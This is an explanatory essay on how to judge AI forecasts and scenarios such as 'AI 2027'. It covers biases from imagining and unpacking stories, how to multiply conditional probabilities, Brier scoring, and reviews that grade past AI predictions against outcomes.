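Someone who tries to picture a world transformed by AI and can't may come away thinking it less likely, though they have learned only that it is hard to picture. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) makes the related point that people find it easier to construct climate futures that follow a familiar script than unprecedented ones. If the same is true of AI, people will more readily imagine modest changes and the plots of well-known films.

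The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people imagine or explain something by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they look for evidence that supports the assumption, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and neglect alternatives. Someone writing a scenario has to keep making that assumption for months. Lifland's median date for AGI moved seven years closer while he worked on *AI 2027*, as Koehler's theory would predict, but a year of rapid progress in AI could have had the same effect.

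Later experiments support the basic finding. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), 22 people imagined some future events often and others rarely. They rated the often-imagined events as more plausible, at 2.93 on average compared with 2.60. The difference and the sample were both small. The events also came from ordinary life, and less is known about events as large as a transformed world.

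A larger experiment also tested a remedy. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, gave 307 students the files of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Both firefighters had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the files contained no evidence about whether risk-takers make better firefighters. Some students explained why risk-takers might do better, some why they might do worse, and some why it might make no difference. All of them then gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) to 13 (much better).

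| What students explained | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 |
| Why they do worse | 5.9 |
| Why it makes no difference | 8.1 |
| Any two of these, one after the other | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining a second possibility removed the bias completely, whichever two possibilities the students explained. In their written reasons, students who had explained two possibilities were just as likely to mention the third as one they had explained, so explaining the second seems to have made them think about alternatives in general. A later study in the same paper found that this effect depends on whether people find the second explanation plausible, so reading "Plateau" after *AI 2027* will probably help less if the reader finds the stall implausible.

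### Unpacking a possibility

A possibility also seems more likely when someone divides it into parts. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this "unpacking" in 1994, and explained it by arguing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Mentioning heart disease and cancer brings to mind more ways of dying than the phrase "natural causes" does. In one of their experiments, students estimated the chance that an American's death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

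But people give too little probability to possibilities that a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without three of the branches, including ignition faults, so those faults now belonged under "other". To match the first group's estimates, "other" should have risen to about 47%, but the second group gave it only 14%.

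Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, saw how this affects political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists considered detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede. Scenario planners hope that such exercises will stop experts from assuming that things will stay the same. The experts did become more willing to believe in change, but they raised the probabilities of so many scenarios that the total exceeded 100%, although only one of the futures could happen. The exercises affected the experts who drew on many different ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, more than the "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, even though the foxes usually made better forecasts.

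A report on AI can cause this error even if every sentence in it is true. If it has a chapter on each of five ways AI might transform the world and one sentence on the chance that it won't, readers will probably overestimate the chance of a transformation. A sceptic could bias readers the other way with a chapter each on shortages of data, electricity, money, customers and political support.

### Stories as evidence

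In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against treating fiction as evidence about the future. People who would never cite *The Terminator* as proof still start discussions of AI from it. Even someone who says that AI won't be like the film is discussing a possibility taken from the film, and may never consider futures that no scriptwriter would have chosen. Yudkowsky added that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give a 60% chance that a character will go through the left door and a 40% chance of the right, but a storyteller has to choose one.

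A film's events are poor evidence of what will happen because writers choose them to hold an audience. Few films show machines quietly doing the accounts for thirty years, however likely that future is, because it would be dull to watch. A careful scenario is better evidence because its writers try to choose events they think could happen. Readers still need to separate the writers' reasons from their skill at storytelling.

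One way to do this is to ask whether an equally skilled writer could have made the opposite future just as gripping. If so, you would be about as likely to find the story gripping whether or not its prediction is true, so by Bayes' rule its grip on you should hardly change your credence. The reasons in the story can still change it. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. Someone who thought there was no way for AI to transform the world by 2040 should raise their estimate after reading a story that contains a believable one, though a reader who had already considered it has much less reason to.

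### Multiplying the steps

If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. After the third step it is already down to 51%, and after the fifth to 33%. A reader who nods at each step as "probably true" can easily finish the story thinking that the ending is probably true too. Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which people overestimated the chance that a plan with many likely steps would succeed and underestimated the chance that it would fail, because failure can happen in many ways that each seem unlikely.

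That 11% is the probability of one story. The story's outcome is more likely, because it could also come about in other ways. Suppose there are five routes to a transformed world, each with an 11% chance, and no two can happen together. The chance of a transformed world by one of these routes is then 55%. So a person can consistently bet against every scenario they read and still think transformation more likely than not. They can also estimate the outcome's probability more accurately by leaving out steps it doesn't need. For example, if AI could take over AI research whether or not anybody stole a model, they can leave the theft out of the calculation.

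A more serious mistake is to multiply probabilities as if the steps were independent. The 80% above already takes the earlier steps into account, but people often estimate each step as it looks today and then multiply.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps can make it look far too unlikely if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is easy to build. If it is easy, each step has a 95% chance of happening. If it is hard, each has a 25% chance. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. But all ten steps happen about 60% of the time in the easy case (0.95^10) and almost never in the hard case, so the scenario's probability is actually about 30%, roughly fifty times higher.

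Nate Silver, who devised the technological Richter scale, published a well-known calculation of this type in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made the overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. The method is suspect, although one win doesn't prove the 2% wrong. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If the six chances had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the overall chance would have been 13%.

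Long lists of steps cause trouble even for people who use conditional probabilities, because few are comfortable giving a step 99%. Someone who splits one step into four and gives each part 90% has cut its chance to 66% without learning anything. A good check is to apply the same method to the opposite outcome. A believer could list ten things that must go right for the world of 2040 to look much like today's, such as no laboratory automating its research and no rival government rushing to catch up. At 80% each, that comes to 11% as well. The chances of transformation and no transformation should add up to 100%, but these add up to 22%, so at least one list must be wrong.

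### Putting a number on a story

Suppose Tomás has just read *AI 2027* and now thinks there is a 50% chance of something like it happening. He can check that estimate in an evening.

He first writes down a broad outcome that people could later confirm, leaving out the story's details. He chooses "By the end of 2040, AI has changed the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did".

Next he lists rival futures, including dull ones, and describes each in about the same detail. The futures can't overlap and must together cover every possibility, so he includes a row for those he hasn't thought of. He gives each row a probability before looking at the total.

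| Future up to the end of 2040 | Transformed? | First estimate | Scaled to 100% | After comparing rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research and changes everything within a few years | Yes | 50% | 31% | 20% |
| AI improves without a sudden leap, but spreads through the economy unusually fast | Yes | 25% | 16% | 12% |
| AI keeps improving, but workplaces adopt it slowly | No | 45% | 28% | 36% |
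| Progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or money | No | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| War, law or a treaty holds AI back | No | 15% | 9% | 8% |
| Something else | Perhaps | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| Total | | 160% | 100% | 100% |

His first estimates add up to 160%, as Tetlock's experts might have led him to expect. Dividing each by 1.6 brings the total to 100%, but assumes that he exaggerated every estimate by the same proportion. He has spent a week on the first future and ten minutes on the others, so he probably exaggerated the first one most. The car diagram suggests that the estimate in his last row is too low.

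He therefore compares the rows in pairs. To check whether a sudden takeover of research is really more likely than slow adoption, he pictures 100 futures, asks how many belong in each row, and decides that it isn't. His final figures give transformation at least a 32% chance, and up to 43% if everything in the last row counts. The expert panel's average was about 35%. If he had ended at 80%, he would have needed a better reason to disagree with the panel than having read a good story.

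These numbers are still guesses, and someone else could fill in the same table and end at 5%.

Finally, Tomás asks what the story added besides vividness. He crosses out the names, dates and dramatic scenes, and lists the remaining claims he hadn't considered before. One is that a stolen model would make both governments hurry. That gives him a reason to expect less caution, but little reason to expect AI to take over research sooner. Another is that a company might keep its best systems to itself, so the public would see the change late. That affects what he should expect to notice, but hardly affects the probability. The leaked memo and the committee vote made him feel that he had watched the events happen, but they shouldn't raise his estimate at all.

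If he can't find a claim that justifies a higher number, he should go back to the one he had before he read the story. Waiting for the feeling to fade may not be enough. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people who had explained an invented theory remained more confident in it a week later. He would do better to spend the next evening writing out the slow-adoption future, year by year.

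## Scoring scenarios and forecasts against what happened

Tomás won't learn until the end of 2040 whether AI has transformed the world, and a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether his 32% was reasonable. He can already check how well other people have predicted AI, because the dates for many of their forecasts have passed. The published assessments of those forecasts seem to contradict one another. Some reviewers find that nearly everyone underestimated AI, while others find that most bold predictions about it have failed.

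### How to grade a forecast

Grading a forecast requires a date and a test that believers and doubters would apply in the same way. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had to define the phrase more precisely before it could say what would prove the prediction wrong. It then gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and wished that Anthropic had also named intermediate milestones.

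A common grade for a probability is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose one of ten events happens. A forecaster who gave each event a 10% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.09, and one who dismissed them all by giving each 0% gets 0.10, where lower is better. The Brier score therefore barely penalises the second forecaster for being certain and wrong. Multiplying the probabilities that this forecaster gave to the actual outcomes, as in the earlier test of absurd-sounding claims, gives a score of zero. To find out whether people were wrong to dismiss AI, a grader should look at the probabilities they gave to the surprises as well as at their average scores.

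### *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027*

Most scenarios don't give probabilities, so graders compare their events and dates with what happened. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, did well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had helped Kokotajlo write the new scenario he was introducing.

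That new scenario was *AI 2027*, and its authors graded it themselves. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the story:

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its pace was 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. Counting to the end of June instead of the beginning gives 0.5. (Lifland later gave the project's own figure for valuations as 44%.)

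Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, across all their numerical predictions, progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used this pace to shift the story's later dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after the scenario was published. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the period would start in December 2027. The same calculation moves its end to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they thought a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030 was more likely.

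The 65% hides large differences between items:

| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

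The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when all 15 count equally. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably chose to average by category instead, which lowered their grade, because they thought computing power was a less useful sign of progress than what AI can do.

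*AI 2027* also predicted how much AI would speed up research on better AI software. Outsiders can't observe this speed-up directly, so both the prediction and the figure it was scored against were guesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked this item as behind schedule, mostly because they had since decided that the early-2025 speed-up was smaller than they thought when they wrote the story.

They found most of the descriptive predictions accurate. As predicted, AI agents appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to attract regular users. But some of these predictions were easy. One was that AI companies would write documents describing how their models should behave, which they were already doing when the scenario came out.

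*Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, was slightly more favorable. It put events in the autumn of 2025 about a month behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A one-month delay after six months means events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace.

By August the project's own estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which predictions it included and how it averaged them. Lifland and colleagues had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise since February may come from that change rather than from faster progress. They called their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because a survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also judged that China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which the scenario has it doing in mid-2026.

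Both scenarios predicted the technology better than how people would respond to it. Even if *AI 2027* had been right about everything so far, that would confirm only the calmer part of its story, because the claims that made it famous are about what happens after AI takes over coding.

### How the authors changed their minds

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their predicted dates for AGI, and many others became less excited too. Developers had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, but it mostly didn't, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

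*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had followed the faster of two possible trends in METR's data. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the time it took for the length of task AI could complete to double, from five and a half months to four (Kokotajlo) and four and a half (Lifland). After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he required AI to complete, from three years of a person's work to one.

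Their August update barely changed the dates but used three methods instead of one. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same answer, but he had guessed the inputs to each. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have been biased towards confirming what they already believed.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

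Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the doubled pace of progress and the 80% share for AI mentioned earlier. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (about 2^0.8). On that measure the world is five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November.

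They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their old model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
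| Extend Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but all four methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so an error in that evidence could shift all the dates. METR spent 11 weeks on its study and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how the tests are analysed. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, and the same 80% share would then mean a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real work. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations.

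Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Refusing payment makes deliberate flattery less likely, but it doesn't narrow the range.

Others who take the METR report seriously have drawn different conclusions from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the line its own safety policy draws for "dramatic" acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is rarely complacent about AI, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some people are overreacting, because a small difference in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way. He also thinks many of them are making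 changes they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the same acceleration.

Forecasters who move their predicted dates later one year and earlier the next aren't necessarily unreliable, because Carlsmith's rule forbids only changes that they expect on average. Even good forecasters should sometimes see events happen that they gave a 4% chance. If the group is surprised in the same direction again next quarter, its model probably still underestimates the pace of AI progress.

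### What forecasters expected in 2022

Kokotajlo's group expects AI to change everything, so its record is of little use for judging doubters' forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful for that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons between June and October 2022. They gave probabilities for events over the following years and decades, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

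Both groups had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities they had given to the results that AI actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
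| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we multiply the probabilities in each column, the specialists gave about 65 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. That exaggerates the difference, because the four results are not independent. All of them depended on language models improving quickly, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

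The same people who underestimated AI progress expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. These forecasts are evidence against the view that people always underestimate technical change. One possible explanation for the difference is that a better language model mostly needs more computing and better software, while cheap hydrogen needs factories, power and customers.

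Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. A forecast of no change can therefore score best on average in a tournament and still be badly wrong on the few questions where something does change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but no more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

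The institute also found that the most accurate forecasters didn't share a particular view of humanity's long-term risks, from AI or anything else. So the tournament gives a reason to trust superforecasters less about AI test scores, but it doesn't help much in deciding whose view of 2100 to believe.

### Why reviewers reach opposite verdicts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, found the same error in more recent forecasts. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results. The public and the superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would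 take six to 18 months.

He included his own forecasts among those that were too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons for his early errors. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 10% to 20% takes the same time as a rise from 2% to 4%. This second mistake resembles exponential growth bias.

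The worst misses were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the reverse. The website tracks 12 of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By 15 August 2026 it had settled five, and four of those were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents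 to join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Todd and the website disagree mostly because they graded different people. Todd looked at the typical answers of large groups, which tend to be cautious. The website chose famous individuals for their boldest statements, and any collection of boldest statements will contain many failures. Five is also a very small sample, and bold claims with early deadlines are settled first. The same list includes Yann LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is about a decade away, but if he is right, the website can't be updated to show it for years.

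The score also depends on the rules for near misses. Suppose a company head predicts that something will happen within six months, and it happens after 18. The website would record a miss, but by Todd's rule the prediction was useful.

A forecast's score also depends on what the grader measures. Hinton made a claim about what AI could do, but he also said that people should stop training as radiologists. The website graded him by counting radiologists in the United States, whose number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Two AI models checked this verdict and agreed with it. The count itself is not in doubt, but it is a poor test of his claim about ability, because AI could be better than people at reading scans even as hospitals hired more radiologists to handle more scans. The count does fairly show that his advice about training was bad.

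People can disagree about whether the same development fulfilled a forecast. *AI 2027* describes the AI systems of 2025 as working "more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the passage fairly accurate because companies had started giving coding agents whole tasks. The website judged that the agents Altman predicted had not joined the workforce. Both verdicts are defensible, since agents were doing real work for programmers in 2025 and very little for most other people.

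In a survey taken around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their forecasts were mostly close on test scores but much too low on revenue. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a test of computer-security skills (62% against 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies had $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts were also much too low on revenue and somewhat too high on test scores.

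| Review | Whose forecasts | Mostly measured by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters and specialists in 2022 | Test scores, climate technology | Too slow on AI, too fast on climate |
| Epoch AI | AI enthusiasts | Test scores, revenue, public concern | About right on tests, too low on revenue, too high on concern |
| Todd | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Test scores, revenue | Too slow |
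| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Their own scenario | Test scores, computing, money | Too fast |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Famous people's boldest claims | AI's abilities and effects on work | Four of five missed |

In mid-2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. The grader rated three of its main predictions as on track and four as open or too early to judge. The prediction that freely available models would fade was rated clearly wrong. The grader also wrote down what evidence would reverse each verdict. More graders should do this, because it makes it harder to bend the rules later for an essay they like.

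### Simon, Minsky and other early failures

Doubters often point out that experts have promised thinking machines before. In 1958 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

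In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions about human-level AI. Of the 95 that gave a date, over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions in that range are exciting, and few people will remember to check them. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet arrived. A claim that AGI is 20 years away deserves little weight without further support.

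The famous failed forecasts are also a selective sample, because people rarely quote the cautious researchers of the period. When Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists in 1972, most thought machines with adult human intelligence were about 50 years away or more. Later experts have sometimes forecast quite well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier survey of 352 AI scientists, covering 32 milestones, with what had happened by the time of ChatGPT, and judged the overall pace they predicted "just right".

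By 1965 programs had proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles that seemed to require intelligence. Simon was right about those achievements but wrong to conclude that machines would soon do the rest of human work. The same kind of conclusion has much better support today, because AI can do far more, including reading and writing, but a high score in mathematics doesn't establish it.

### From test scores to a changed world

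Todd thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, but he agrees that it has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most forecasters expected. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems would have been right, and so would someone who predicted that most people's jobs would be much the same in late 2026.

Part of the reason is that the tests are simpler than real work. RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks, gives an AI quick and clear feedback, usually on one problem at a time. Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a good score doesn't show that AI can do the whole job. Work in a hospital or a building firm is even less like the test.

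Test scores also don't show which of the main theories of what comes next is right. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. One reason is that two people can predict the same scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, whose work on explosive growth appeared earlier, has argued that AGI is decades away, and he disagrees with Lifland mainly about how closely test scores track progress towards it. If both of them expected a result, then by Bayes' rule it gives an observer no reason to shift towards either view.

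Revenue is better evidence, because customers pay only if they expect AI to be useful. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion by July 2026, faster than almost anyone predicted. That is still less than a tenth of 1% of world output. If revenue kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, it would pass 1% within about two years, which should surprise anyone who expects slow adoption. But revenue measures what people spend on AI, not how much more the economy produces because of it. A company can buy AI systems for all its staff and gain very little until it reorganises.

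Public reaction has been harder to predict than either. The enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey expected 2% of Americans to call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. *AI 2027* also overestimated public concern. Governments respond partly to what voters care about, so a scenario can get every technical date right and still be wrong about the laws, strikes or treaties that follow.

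Most of the good scores are evidence against only one row in Tomás's table of futures, the one in which progress stalls for lack of data, electricity or money. He gave that row 13%. If he ruled out a stall completely and shared its 13% among the other rows in proportion, his estimate for a transformed world would rise from 32% to about 37%. METR's finding, if it holds up, should move his estimate further, because it bears directly on whether AI can take over AI research. To choose between fast and slow adoption, he needs different evidence, such as how many working hours AI assists with outside the technology industry. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.
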